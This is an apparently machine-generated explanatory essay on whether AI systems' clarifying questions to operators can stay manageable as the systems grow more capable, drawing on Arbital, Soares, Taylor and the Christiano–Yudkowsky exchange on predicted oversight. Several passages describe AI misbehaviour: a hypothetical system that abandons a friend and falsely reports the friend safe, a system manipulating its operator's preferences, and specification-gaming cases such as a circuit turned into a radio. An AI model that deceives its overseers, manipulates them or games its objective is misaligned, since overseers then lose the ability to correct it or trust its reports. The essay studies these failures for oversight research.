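# Whether AI systems' questions to their operators stay manageable as the systems grow more capable

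## What it means for an AI system to query its operators

A query is any question or request for permission that an AI system puts to its operators, the people who give it tasks and answer its questions. The system can stop before or during a task to ask what they meant. For example, a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software for a user, makes a query when it asks which database to use for a new project. AI safety researchers have proposed queries as a safeguard for far more powerful systems, because written instructions rarely cover every case. But answering takes human time, and a more capable system may find more to ask about. Researchers disagree on whether operators could keep up with its questions.

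### Systems that finish a task and stop

A task system is an AI system built to complete a bounded task and then stop. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out the idea for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Such a system follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources, and further effort should gain it nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "genie", as opposed to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives "build a million houses" and "cure cancer" as examples of tasks. Both are vague, so people would have to explain, for example, what counts as a good house, though the system would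 do most of the intellectual work.

Arbital lists several reasons why a task system might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. The first is that it can ask its user about a doubtful point before or during the task, while there is still time to change course. It also needs only as much power as the task requires, and the task ends. Describing how to cure cancer without killing patients is hard, but it may be simpler than describing everything people value. According to the entry, these advantages might only bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and users who command such a system face a continuing temptation to misuse it. The entry also notes that asking helps only if the system recognises that a situation is ambiguous.

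People already give bounded tasks to much weaker systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and Claude-based agents, and found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was working for longer without human input.

### What counts as an ambiguity

An ambiguity is a point on which the instructions and examples given so far fit more than one course of action. Many ambiguities are mundane. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the examples of "Who was the president?", which can't be answered without a year, and a question about when a television series starts, which depends on the country. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out of requests to deep research agents, which search the literature and write reports. The study collected requests that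 three junior researchers had reworded after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final wording added information that the first had lacked. The first wording omitted the scope of the question (such as a period or a population) in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Some requests lacked more than one of these.

Examples can also be ambiguous, as a well-known but undocumented story illustrates. Researchers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to detect tanks hidden in a forest. It sorts their photographs very well, but they then discover that every photograph with a tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph without one on a cloudy day, so the network has only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of the story, collected versions going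 back to 1992 and found that they contradict one another and lead to no primary source. In some versions the network confuses American with Soviet tanks, and in others the giveaway is the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. The story probably began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s.

The parable works as a thought experiment whether or not it happened. The photographs fit at least three concepts: tanks versus no tanks, sunny versus cloudy days, and bright versus dim pictures. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* points out that a person looking at them might notice this and ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" Someone who found drawing easier than talking could draw a picture that distinguishes these concepts, such as a tank under a cloudy sky.

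A learning program can ask many questions about the wrong concept. Suppose a system meant to recognise tanks has learned to detect brightness instead, and is unsure only how bright a picture has to be. It shows the operator half-lit fields of random pixels and asks whether each one is a tank. The operator, who doesn't know what the system is doing, truthfully answers no every time. The system concludes that only very bright pictures qualify. It has used the operator's time to locate the boundary of the wrong concept more exactly. Arbital contrasts this with noticing that the operator may have had a different concept in mind. A single picture of a tank on a cloudy day, labelled as a tank, would have ruled out brightness.

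The system can think of showing that picture only if "tank" is already among the concepts it is considering. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues write in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that classifiers that track their own uncertainty can flag the right pictures if they contain a variable for whether light matters, but that getting the right variables is the difficult part. Some learners abstain and ask whenever their remaining hypotheses disagree, but they too can compare only the hypotheses they have. The same problem can arise even when the photographs are taken carefully. The MIRI talk describes a classifier that has seen only pictures of house cats and dogs, which don't determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat.

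Two papers made this a research problem. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argued that a system learning human values from labelled examples must identify plausibly relevant dimensions about which the examples give no information, and query its operators about them. Taylor and colleagues (2016) set the task of "inductive ambiguity identification", which means developing reliable methods for finding such gaps and "querying the user only when necessary".

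The condition "only when necessary" is important because most ambiguities do not matter. Soares imagined a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns. An ambiguity is relevant if operators who understood it would care how it was resolved. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests an image of a family having breakfast. The system could ask what the family is eating, what kind of wood the table is made of, or countless other things. The question about the wood seems less useful unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Relevance depends on the purpose of the request, which the user may not have stated.

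### From an ambiguity to a sound answer

Resolving an ambiguity by asking an operator takes four steps, each of which can fail while the others work. The system has to notice the ambiguity, decide to ask about it, and put it into words, and the operator has to give a sound answer.

An agent can notice that a question is missing details and still not ask about them, as experiments by Wen and colleagues show. They removed details from research questions and sorted three agents' responses into those that asked the user, those that stated an assumption and carried on, and those that showed no awareness of a gap. On the most heavily stripped questions from one of their three collections, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked in 18.1% of runs, stated an assumption in 7.6% and showed no awareness in 74.3%. When DR Tulu-8B, a smaller agent, noticed a gap, it nearly always guessed, stating an assumption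 in 12.6% of runs and asking in 0.2%.

Because these categories rest on what an agent writes down, they can miss things it noticed but didn't mention. Su and Cardie tested ten models that are now old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time. These scores somewhat overstate their ability, because they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. When simply told to answer, the models typically did so more than 95% of the time, and even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

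A system that decides to ask can still word its question too poorly to get a useful answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) includes a case in which a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, a tax item, from a table covering both 2018 and 2019. One system replied, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the system gave a wrong figure. Another asked, "Which period are you asking about?", learned that the user meant the end of 2019, and answered correctly. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, but the generic question gave the user no hint of what was missing.

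The last step is the operator's answer, which is sound if the operator has understood the question and would stand by the reply on reflection. *User querying* lists things that can go wrong when an advanced AI checks a possibly bad action with its user. The user may not be able to tell reliably which of the flagged actions are bad. The details may be impenetrable, as if AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had to explain to a person why a move is weak. And a system trying hard to get its point across might end up steering the user's judgement. Better wording may not close a concept gap, where the system draws a distinction that its operators have no concept for.

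In most experiments, a program answers the AI system's questions in place of a person. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested separately whether coding agents detect missing information, ask targeted questions and use the replies. They shortened 500 descriptions of real software problems and had a language model with the full text play the user. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Agents did not always use good replies. Qwen 3 Coder, for example, sometimes searched the code for the files it needed to change after the simulated user had already identified them. The simulated user answered only from the full text, said so when a detail was missing from it, and never got tired or misunderstood a question. The results therefore show what agents gain from good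 answers, but not how often people would give them.

### Clarifying questions and approval requests

An AI system queries its operators either to get permission or to clarify the task. According to Anthropic's documentation for software developers, Claude stops work until the user replies, whether it needs permission to use a tool, for instance to delete files, or an answer to a question, such as which database to use.

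A clarifying question asks for information the system lacks, and the operator has to supply or choose an answer. An approval request proposes a specific action for the operator to allow or refuse. It need not involve any ambiguity. If a rule requires a person to confirm every deletion, the system will ask each time, even when it is completely clear what its operators want. Approval requests can also take less effort, since an operator can approve an action without reading it but has to give at least some reply to an open question.

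Some measurements combine requests for information with requests for permission. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks with missing information, counts a run as containing clarification if the agent makes either kind of request. A higher count could mean that an agent notices more ambiguities, or only that it seeks permission more often. The distinction matters less for the operator's workload, because both kinds of request take the operator's time.

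### When queries outrun the operator

The query rate is the number of queries per task or per unit of time. The two can move separately, because a system that asks less on each task may also get through more tasks. An invented example shows how they combine. Suppose that one operator can give 30 careful answers an hour, or one every two minutes. The load on that operator is

queries per hour = tasks per hour × queries per task

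and anything above 30 is too much.

| Tasks per hour | 1 query per task | 3 queries per task | 10 queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 40 | 40 | 120 | 400 |

At two tasks an hour, the operator can answer even ten queries per task. At ten tasks an hour, three queries per task fill the hour exactly, and a fourth raises the load to 40 queries an hour. If the operator still spends two minutes on each answer, ten queries an hour go unanswered, and an eight-hour day ends with 80 waiting and the tasks that depend on them paused. Answering all 40 would leave 90 seconds for each. At 40 tasks an hour, even one query per task is too many. The bottom right corner of the table, at 400 queries an hour, would take 14 operators, or one operator spending nine seconds on each answer.

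A system need not ask about every ambiguity it notices. It can use a filter, which is any rule or model that decides which ones reach the operator. If the system in the example notices 100 ambiguities in each of ten hourly tasks, the filter must hold back 97 of every 100 to keep the load at 30. If it notices 1,000 in each, the filter must hold back 997 of every 1,000. The operator never sees what the filter removes, even when it is relevant. *user querying* describes a similar danger, that a truly bad action might fall outside the top 1,000 suspects the user has time to check.

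Queries are therefore "manageable" if operators have time to answer them and the answers are good enough to act on. An operator who approves 40 requests an hour without reading them meets only the first condition. One cause of poor answers is query fatigue, the decline in the care and accuracy of people's answers as queries accumulate. But even an operator who receives one query a day may be unable to answer it soundly if it depends on a distinction he or she has never had reason to draw.

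## The case that more capable systems will find more ambiguities than operators can answer

Soares imagined a system that learns what people value from examples of outcomes that its programmers have rated as good or bad. The examples leave a lot unclear, so the system asks questions. It spends the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about differences in elevation. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether the people in a good outcome need to have brains.

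Each of these questions is fair, because the examples don't show whether wind matters or whether brains do. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but the system has only the ratings to go on.

The question about brains is also less absurd than it sounds. Suppose the programmers give high ratings to real cases of happy people and low ratings to real cases of pointless suffering. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things are valuable when they proclaim their happiness, and a system following that rule could fill the world with animatronic puppets. One example of a smiling puppet with a low rating would count against the rule, but the programmers could easily leave it out because it wouldn't occur to them that the system needed it. Soares called such generalisations "unforeseen inductions". People can't list the points that are too obvious for them to think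 of, so the system has to find those points and ask about them. The worry is that a more capable system will find so many other points that the operators never get to the ones that matter.

### Why capability could add ambiguities

A system can compare only the concepts it has, so one with more concepts can notice more ambiguities. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives an example in which one user holds up strawberries and other objects in front of a webcam, and a second user presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. Two goals fit this training equally well: strawberries, and whatever makes the second user press the button. A system can consider the second goal, and so ask which one is intended, only if it understands people well enough to model the second user.

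If someone shows an AI system a picture of a pink car and tells it to "do this", the person might want more pink in the camera's view, more pictures from the programmer, or more people photographing cars. The system can consider these readings only if it knows about things beyond the picture, such as cameras and programmers, so a system that knows about more things will have more readings to choose from.

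More capable systems also face more ambiguities because they can do more things. Arbital uses the task of painting every car on Earth pink as a test case. The task raises few questions for a robot with a can of spray paint. A far more powerful system might paint everything pink to be sure of including anything that could count as a car. It might use white paint and pink lighting because white paint is cheaper, or build self-replicating machines that carry on after they have painted the last car. The user meant none of this, but had no need to rule it out when instructing the weaker robot. The Arbital entry also recommends that the system ask before it develops any new technology or takes over any new resources, so a system that invents more would have to ask more.

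Soares used a simplified example to show why strong search leads away from familiar cases. In it, outcomes vary along three dimensions: how many human-shaped objects appear to be happy, how large they are on average, and how much moral worth they have on average. Almost everything people have experienced lies in one small region of this space, where the objects are about two metres tall and are real people. A system can't learn from examples in that region whether size or moral worth matters, because neither varies much there. This does no harm while the system stays in the region, but a system searching for the highest count will leave it, because the way to get the most happy-looking objects is to make them tiny and mindless. Soares quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push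 the others to extreme values.

Even weak systems have found solutions that their designers did not anticipate. Soares described a 2002 experiment in which a simple evolutionary algorithm was used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on its own circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. On a simulated board with every feature that people thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator. A commenter on Arbital recounts a similar case in which researchers trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to bring that about. The robot held the block where it appeared in its cameras to be in the slot, although it was far away. The researchers solved the problem by also giving the system the positions of the robot's joints.

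These cases support only part of the worry. They show that search can reach outcomes its designers never considered, but neither the algorithm nor the robot detected that its goal was ambiguous, and neither would have asked about it. A system that searches well but can't detect ambiguities will ask too few questions. Operators would get too many only if systems got better at detecting ambiguities as they got better at searching, and developers trained them to ask about the ambiguities they detected. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested mostly asked too little.

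For the long term, Taylor and colleagues rejected safety methods that depend on a system's ignorance of something it could discover, or on its failure to think of a strategy. They also argued that loopholes become subtler, more numerous and more consequential once systems pursue realistic goals in the world. Keeping a system's concepts few and simple so that it asks fewer questions is a method of the kind they rejected, and such a system will still act on the ambiguities it misses.

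Greater capability can also remove ambiguities. Someone who asks "Who was the president?" during a conversation about the Cuban missile crisis probably means the American president in 1962, and a system that knows more history and follows the conversation better doesn't need to ask. The argument from capability therefore gives a reason to expect new ambiguities, but it doesn't establish that they will outnumber those that better understanding resolves.

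### How fast the questions could grow

Suppose a system has found n yes-or-no questions that its instructions leave open, and that the answer to one doesn't help predict the answers to the others. Each combination of answers is a different reading of the instructions, so there are 2ⁿ readings, and each additional question doubles that number. The table compares the number of readings with the number of questions needed to settle everything, and with the time an operator would need at two minutes per answer.

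| Open distinctions (n) | Possible readings (2ⁿ) | Questions that settle them all | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 20 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 40 minutes |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes |

A task with n two-way ambiguities can have 2ⁿ readings, but an operator can narrow them to one by answering n questions, because a well-chosen yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining readings. Ten questions are enough to get from 1,024 readings to one. The operator's work therefore grows only in proportion to n. That can still be too much, since resolving a thousand ambiguities would take most of a working week for a single task.

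The number of questions depends heavily on whether the distinctions are independent. Wind may matter a great deal for spraying cars outdoors but not for painting them indoors. If the answers depend on one another like this, the system has to ask about combinations. In the worst case there is no pattern, and the operator has to judge each of the 2ⁿ combinations separately, or 1,024 for only ten distinctions. People's preferences surely have more pattern than that, so the real number should lie between the independent case and the worst case.

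Taylor and colleagues discuss KWIK ("knows what it knows"), a method for learning algorithms that ask whenever their hypotheses disagree. The number of questions is usually at most a polynomial in the number of dimensions of the hypothesis space. But this guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is correct, and efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. One variant tolerates cases in which no hypothesis is correct, but the number of labels a person has to supply may then grow exponentially, even when the hypotheses are simple linear ones. For n = 20, a polynomial such as n² is 400, while the exponential 2ⁿ is more than a million.

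An operator can sometimes settle many questions with one answer. An operator who is told that a system has a hundred questions about painting cars might reply that only the colour matters. That would settle nearly all of them, but it would also permit poisonous paint. The operator can't know everything that such a broad answer covers, and the system was asking because it had thought of things the operator hadn't.

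The system could instead ask which distinctions matter at all. If exactly one of 1,024 matters, the system can find it with ten questions by asking each time whether it is in the first half of the remaining list. But the first question requires the operator to look through 512 distinctions, so a small number of questions can still be a lot of work.

### The circularity argument

Most distinctions don't matter, but the circularity argument holds that the system can't filter out the irrelevant ones and ask only about the rest, because it would already need to know what it was going to ask. A commenter on Arbital came close to stating this argument, writing that if a system is using examples to learn what a "user" is or what a "user" "wants", it can't treat that problem as already solved each time it has to generalise from examples. Combining this comment with the points that Soares and Taylor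 and colleagues made gives the following reconstruction of the argument.

1. More capable systems draw more distinctions.
2. Instructions and examples leave most of these distinctions open.
3. Only a few of the open distinctions matter to the operators.
4. Picking out those few requires knowing what the operators value.
5. That knowledge is what the queries were meant to supply.

If this argument is right, a capable system can't tell which ambiguities matter until it has asked about them. It must either ask about nearly everything, which overwhelms the operators, or drop questions without knowing which ones are important.

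This conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as stated. Premise 4 is about knowing whether people care about a distinction, but a system may be asking which way they want it settled. An architect who doesn't know where a particular client wants the staircase still knows that clients care where it goes, and so knows to ask. The argument would need a stronger premise 5, in which queries are the system's only source of both kinds of knowledge.

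But the architect has met many clients and lived in houses. Soares's system has no such experience, and it is asking whether brains matter at all. The circularity is real when a system doesn't know whether people care about a distinction. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that know about people only what their operators have told them, and for distinctions so new that general knowledge of people doesn't help.

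Premise 4 also leaves open how much the system has to know about human values. A bounded task seems to require much less than a complete account of them. If a complete account were necessary, a filter would be as hard to build as what it was meant to help with. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* calls for only enough knowledge of values to give the system some idea of which outcomes its users would find acceptable once the task is over. For example, a system painting cars needs to know that people object to poison, but not how to weigh liberty against equality.

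Replying to the commenter who raised the circularity problem, another Arbital contributor agreed but suggested that a system could use earlier, easier inferences to guide later, harder ones. It might first learn that people care more about living things than about landscapes, and so ask the question about brains before the one about wind. The same contributor warned that designers would have to think carefully about how this works and how far they can trust the earliest inferences. If the system first learns that people care about how things look, it will put questions about appearance first and may never ask about brains.

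It is also unclear how accurate the filter would have to be. Suppose that ten ambiguities in a task are relevant, and that the filter lets through all ten along with 1% of the irrelevant ones. A system that notices 1,000 ambiguities will then ask its operators about 20 questions, half of them worth asking. If a more capable system notices 100,000 and uses the same filter, it will ask about 1,010 questions, of which only 10 are worth asking. To keep the number at 20, the filter would have to let through only one irrelevant ambiguity in 10,000. Partial knowledge of what is relevant is therefore enough only if the filter's error rate falls as quickly as the list of ambiguities grows.

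Resolving these ambiguities may be easier than their number suggests. Many of the extra distinctions that a very capable system draws could be trivial, such as the exact position of each drop of paint, and one general rule could dismiss millions of them. The hard cases are distinctions unlike anything people have expressed a view on.

Premise 3 is less secure than it looks, because the number of relevant ambiguities may grow with the total. If the number stays at ten, a good enough filter solves the problem. But if 1% of all ambiguities are relevant, however many there are, a system that notices 100,000 will have 1,000 good questions, too many for the operators even with a perfect filter. Soares cited Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex and fragile, meaning that they have many separate parts and getting even one wrong could destroy nearly all the value of an outcome. If this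 is true, there could be many relevant ambiguities, and missing one could be very harmful. Soares assumed the thesis without defending it. It also concerns human values as a whole, whereas a task that ends soon and changes little should involve only some of them.

### Soares's partial answer

Soares considered two ways of finding the important ambiguities directly. One was to study how people learn concepts from very few examples. A child who has seen three horses usually takes the word "horse" to cover all horses and nothing else, although "horses that live on this farm" fits the examples just as well. The other was to look for a compact rule that identifies the ambiguities worth asking about. Simplicity is a natural candidate, since Arbital defines an inductive ambiguity as a case where more than one simple concept fits the data. A simplicity rule would exclude endless contrived readings,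 but wind speed is also a simple concept, so a system that ranked its questions this way might well ask about wind speed before it asked about brains.

The system's own knowledge of people is a more promising source of help. Soares suggested that a sufficiently refined model of humans may already contain the data needed to infer that people are more likely to care about brains than about breezes. The difficulty would be designing the system to use this data in exactly the right way. A commenter on Arbital made much the same point about the tank photographs, arguing that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two ways of classifying a new picture, so the problem seemed to be the system's motivation rather than its ability to infer. The commenter's first thought was to build systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems work, including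 when they ask for clarification.

Inferring preferences from a model of the operator is a serious reply to the circularity argument, because it gives the system a source of knowledge other than queries. Soares sketched a "do what I mean" architecture in which the designers mark off part of the system's model of the world as the model of the operator, write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from it, and have the system rate outcomes by those preferences. Soares thought this might be enough for concrete goals, such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions, but perhaps not for goals that the operators themselves don't yet understand.

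People's preferences are complicated and often contradictory, and what someone appears to prefer can be misleading. Soares imagined an operator who needs to hide a friend. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on the operator, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts these reports would be happier with the second option, but most people would reject it if they knew the facts. A system that learned only from the operator's reactions would wrongly conclude that the operator prefers it.

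The system might also find it easier to change the operator's preferences than to satisfy them. Designers can't prevent this by forbidding the system to influence the operator, since every query has some influence on the person who answers it. Soares gave an extreme case in which a very powerful system finds an extraordinarily persuasive moral argument and asks the operator whether it is valid. If the argument is persuasive but wrong, hearing it may leave the operator unable to recognize the error, and asking more questions would not help.

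Soares's 2015 paper describes a system that begins with labelled examples and very little else. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which contains much evidence of what people care about. The example of a system that asks about wind for a week, taken literally, therefore describes these models poorly. But getting a system to use what it knows is still difficult. Su and Cardie found that models could recognise ambiguous questions but rarely asked about them.

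### Which premises the replies dispute

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that a system should predict what its operators would say and consult them only occasionally. This contradicts premise 5. The system would learn most of what people want from a general model of them and use the occasional query as a check.

Another proposal is to weigh the expected benefit of an answer against the disruption of asking for it. This softens premise 4, because the system needs only a rough estimate of how much a question matters. Overestimating the importance of a question about wind patterns wastes two minutes of the operator's time, but underestimating the importance of one about brains may mean the system never asks it.

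The proposal to ask only about large or irreversible effects challenges Premise 4 more directly. Arbital describes the hope that "big impact" will turn out to be a much simpler idea than "bad impact", which depends on the details of what people value. A system could then ask its user about every large effect, such as a change in the weather, without first working out which ones are bad.

The remaining reply is that questions gradually stop as the system learns. On this view, queries do supply the knowledge, but premise 2 does not stay true, because each answer also settles some ambiguities for later tasks. This works only if answers settle ambiguities faster than new ones appear, and growing capability is not the only source of new ones. Taylor and colleagues imagined an army that hears about a tank detector and starts disguising its tanks, so that the detector has to classify pictures unlike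 any it has processed before.

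## The case for predicting operators' answers and asking only occasionally

An AI system that can predict what its operators would say doesn't need to ask them every time. Christiano argued for this approach around the end of 2015, in a discussion with the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI. Yudkowsky had in mind a genie that takes short-term objectives from people, describes its plans and their probable consequences for people to check, carries out the plans, and waits for the next request. Christiano preferred an "act-based" agent, which gets its objectives by predicting what a person would say if asked. He thought the genie's only advantage was that it makes no prediction errors about people.

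### Why asking every time could become impractical

A genie of this kind needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision, and Christiano expected this to quickly become impractical. He wrote in the summary of *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, a Future of Life Institute research grant, that human control becomes more limiting and more expensive as AI becomes more capable.

The burden on operators grows partly because a system that makes 100 times as many decisions needs 100 times as many answers. Christiano thought the growth could be exponential, because operators will need AI advice to answer hard questions. Suppose an operator can't judge a plan for a new factory alone and consults an AI adviser. If the adviser is also a genie, it has to ask people about its own decisions, and those people may need advisers too.

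Suppose, for example, that the advice behind each answer raises ten further questions for people. One question about the factory then leads to ten questions from the first layer of advisers, 100 from the second and 1,000 from the third. Answering all 1,111 would take about 37 hours at two minutes each, and every further layer would multiply the total by about ten.

The example assumes that the questions stay too hard for people to answer without help. If the questions get easier at each layer, as the parts of a large job often do, the chain ends after a few steps. Christiano didn't estimate how long such chains would be.

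### How the proposal works

Christiano described how to take any genie that behaves safely when people are involved and turn it into a "pseudo-genie" that rarely involves them.

1. The system works as the original genie would until it reaches a point where the genie would consult an operator or give one a chance to intervene.
2. With a small probability, say 1%, it contacts the operator and acts on the real answer.
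3. Otherwise it predicts the operator's answer and acts as if the operator had given it.

The real answers also serve as training data. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano described a system that asks its overseer to rate a random fraction of the actions it proposes, and uses the ratings to train a model of the overseer's judgement. The overseer can consult the system before answering. As the system improves, it gives the overseer better advice, so it learns from an increasingly capable overseer.

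The system should pick the occasions at random, because examples that people collect in advance can contain accidental patterns that don't hold later, like the sunny days in the tank photographs. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends labelling a random subset of the cases that arise in use, so that the training examples resemble the cases the system has to predict. If an army starts disguising its tanks, the system will soon ask about some of the disguised ones.

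A system that reaches 1,000 decision points would normally need 1,000 answers, or more than 33 hours of an operator's time. At a 1% consultation rate it needs about ten, which take 20 minutes. The saving is larger still when operators need advice. If each answer raises *b* further questions and the system puts a fraction *p* of them to people, then each real answer leads on average to a total of

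1 + bp + (bp)² + (bp)³ + …

real answers, counting itself. This sum stays finite if *bp* is less than 1, in which case it equals 1/(1 − *bp*). In the factory example *b* is 10. With *p* at 1%, the sum is about 1.1, so one real answer requires on average only about a tenth of another. If *p* were 10% or more, the chain would again grow without limit.

Predicted answers can also cover cases that no one thought to write a rule for. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* discusses a trading system with a rule to buy any asset whose price is expected to rise by tomorrow. The rule can go wrong if someone freezes the asset or if the purchase causes legal or ethical problems. A system that predicts its overseer's judgement could turn down such a purchase without having a rule against it.

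### When the pseudo-genie could fail

Christiano made two claims about the construction. The weak claim is that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would also have failed catastrophically. This is close to true by definition, because a pseudo-genie that predicts every answer correctly does what the genie would have done. But no system predicts people perfectly, so it offers limited reassurance.

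The strong claim is that, if the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that seems "obviously and badly wrong" or if the original genie would have failed too. If this is right, a system can make many small errors in predicting its operators' answers and still be safe.

Christiano argued that most prediction errors don't lead to the failure alignment researchers fear most, in which a system competently pursues a goal that people don't share. A system that mispredicts its operator will do something that isn't quite what the operator wanted, and the operator can usually correct it. In Christiano's example, a system doesn't need a full account of human values, or a precise definition of dying, to predict that its operator wouldn't give an instruction that would foreseeably kill the operator. Christiano thought that losing control of one's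 machines was not much subtler than dying, and that the argument would hold even if systems predicted people much less well than people predict each other.

Christiano set aside one exception, in which a system comes to believe that it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the operator. Such a system might make predictions that seem badly wrong to everyone outside.

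Yudkowsky first objected that some catastrophes involve no prediction error. A system that searches hard for plans its operator would approve may find one that the operator would approve by mistake. It correctly predicts a "yes", carries out the plan, and the operator dies. Christiano answered that both claims apply only to a genie that is already safe with people involved, and that a genie that proposed such a plan to a real operator would have failed in the same way. This answer defends both claims, but it assumes a safe genie, and building one is the hardest part of the problem. Yudkowsky then largely accepted the weak claim, and the disagreement narrowed to how accurate the predictions would be.

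### Yudkowsky's objections to relying on predictions

Yudkowsky (2015) pointed out that a person who has answered 99 questions knows things that a person asked only the hundredth does not. Suppose a system that paints cars has predicted its operator's approval for a new paint, a new supplier and 97 other changes. The first question it actually asks is about the drying time of a paint the operator has never heard of. The operator may answer differently than if they had followed the whole project, and the system then learns from that answer.

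Christiano had already noted that people would need to behave slightly differently when instructing a pseudo-genie. They might, for example, first ask for a summary of the earlier decisions, which takes time and requires them to trust the summary. Yudkowsky didn't consider the problem fatal. He thought that if a genie could reliably predict its orders, converting it would take much less work than building it had, even allowing for what people remember from earlier queries.

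Yudkowsky also questioned what "obviously and badly wrong" means. In one example, a person can look into ten barrels and an AI system can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The system predicts "red" for the tenth, but that barrel contains white balls, and the person shouts that red is nothing like white. The prediction was reasonable given the evidence, but to the person it was a gross error.

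The barrels stand for questions of value that intelligence alone doesn't settle, because several different answers would each survive careful reflection. A system can reason much better than people and still not know which answer its operators hold. Yudkowsky called the possible gap between what a good modeller would expect people to object to and what they would actually object to "exactly the case for continuing to have humans in the loop". *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* similarly argues that people are by definition the more accurate source on human values, and that AI is unlikely to work out what they want in completely new situations without asking them.

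Christiano's strong claim is true in the barrel example if people decide what counts as obviously wrong, because the prediction about the tenth barrel is then an obvious error. But the claim is then less useful, because the system cannot recognise that error in advance. Yudkowsky was willing to accept the claim if a "good enough" prediction means an accurate one.

Small and reasonable errors can also add up. Yudkowsky imagined an important remark that a person would make in at least one of 100 rounds of instructions. Suppose the chance of hearing it is 1% in each round, independently of the others. The chance of hearing it at least once in 100 rounds is then

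1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. In any single round the likeliest prediction is that the person says nothing, and this prediction is right 99% of the time. A system that always acts on the likeliest prediction will therefore go through all 100 rounds without the remark. Consulting the real person in a random 1% of rounds barely helps, because the person must be both consulted and moved to speak in the same round. The chance of that happening at least once in 100 rounds is about 1%.

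Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a person who had said nothing for 99 rounds would be very likely to speak in the last one, so predicting silence would be a large and visible error. That reply works if the person's reason to speak grows stronger over the rounds. But a system with only partial knowledge of people might miss that reason, and the decline may be gradual, spread over a million rounds with no last one.

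Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had suggested training a classifier to flag any instruction that a person would have a 1% chance of objecting to vigorously. This classifier would catch the remark, but it would flag all 100 rounds, so the operator would again have to answer every one. The system could instead sample its predictions in proportion to their probability, so that the simulated person spoke in about one round in 100. This would restore the 63%, but the remark might come at a moment when no real person would have had reason to make it.

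Christiano's last comment restated why the argument mattered to the larger research project, rather than answering these cases one by one. He held that anyone who could build a safe genie would have a relatively clear path to removing most of the human involvement. Yudkowsky thought that most genies worth building would be unable to make reliable predictions at the most critical moments, so converting them would fail at that step. For example, a genie might be able to make a burrito safely but not predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano doubted that a system could carry out an instruction such as "do no harm" without predicting what its user would describe as harm. If it could not, the genie would need much the same knowledge of people as the pseudo-genie.

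### Learning when to ask

A system might also learn when its operators want to be asked, as Christiano proposed in a comment on Arbital's entry on ambiguous inductions. If operators said they found questions about wind tedious, the system would predict which other questions they would find tedious.

The circularity problem applies here too, as someone, most likely Yudkowsky, pointed out in a reply. Suppose the system has wrongly concluded that its operator is whoever is typing. An intern who dislikes interruptions tells it to stop asking, and it stops asking everyone. The mistake is hard to discover because the people who could correct it no longer get questions. Asking at random offers some protection, provided the system keeps asking at its 1% rate regardless of what it believes people want.

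Christiano seems to answer that easier inferences can guide harder ones. The system would then have to learn who its operators are before it learns when they like to be asked. Designers could check that first step directly, but they would have more trouble checking the many later inferences that depend on it.

In another Arbital comment, Christiano proposed treating nearly all such difficulties as learning problems, and suggested finding out empirically which of them were hard. Yudkowsky (2016) replied that researchers might not find out before they needed to know. A simple system could seem to learn a concept perfectly only because it was tested on the same problems it was trained on, and its results would then be no evidence of how a far more capable system would handle the new situations it would face.

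### How well language models predict one person's answers

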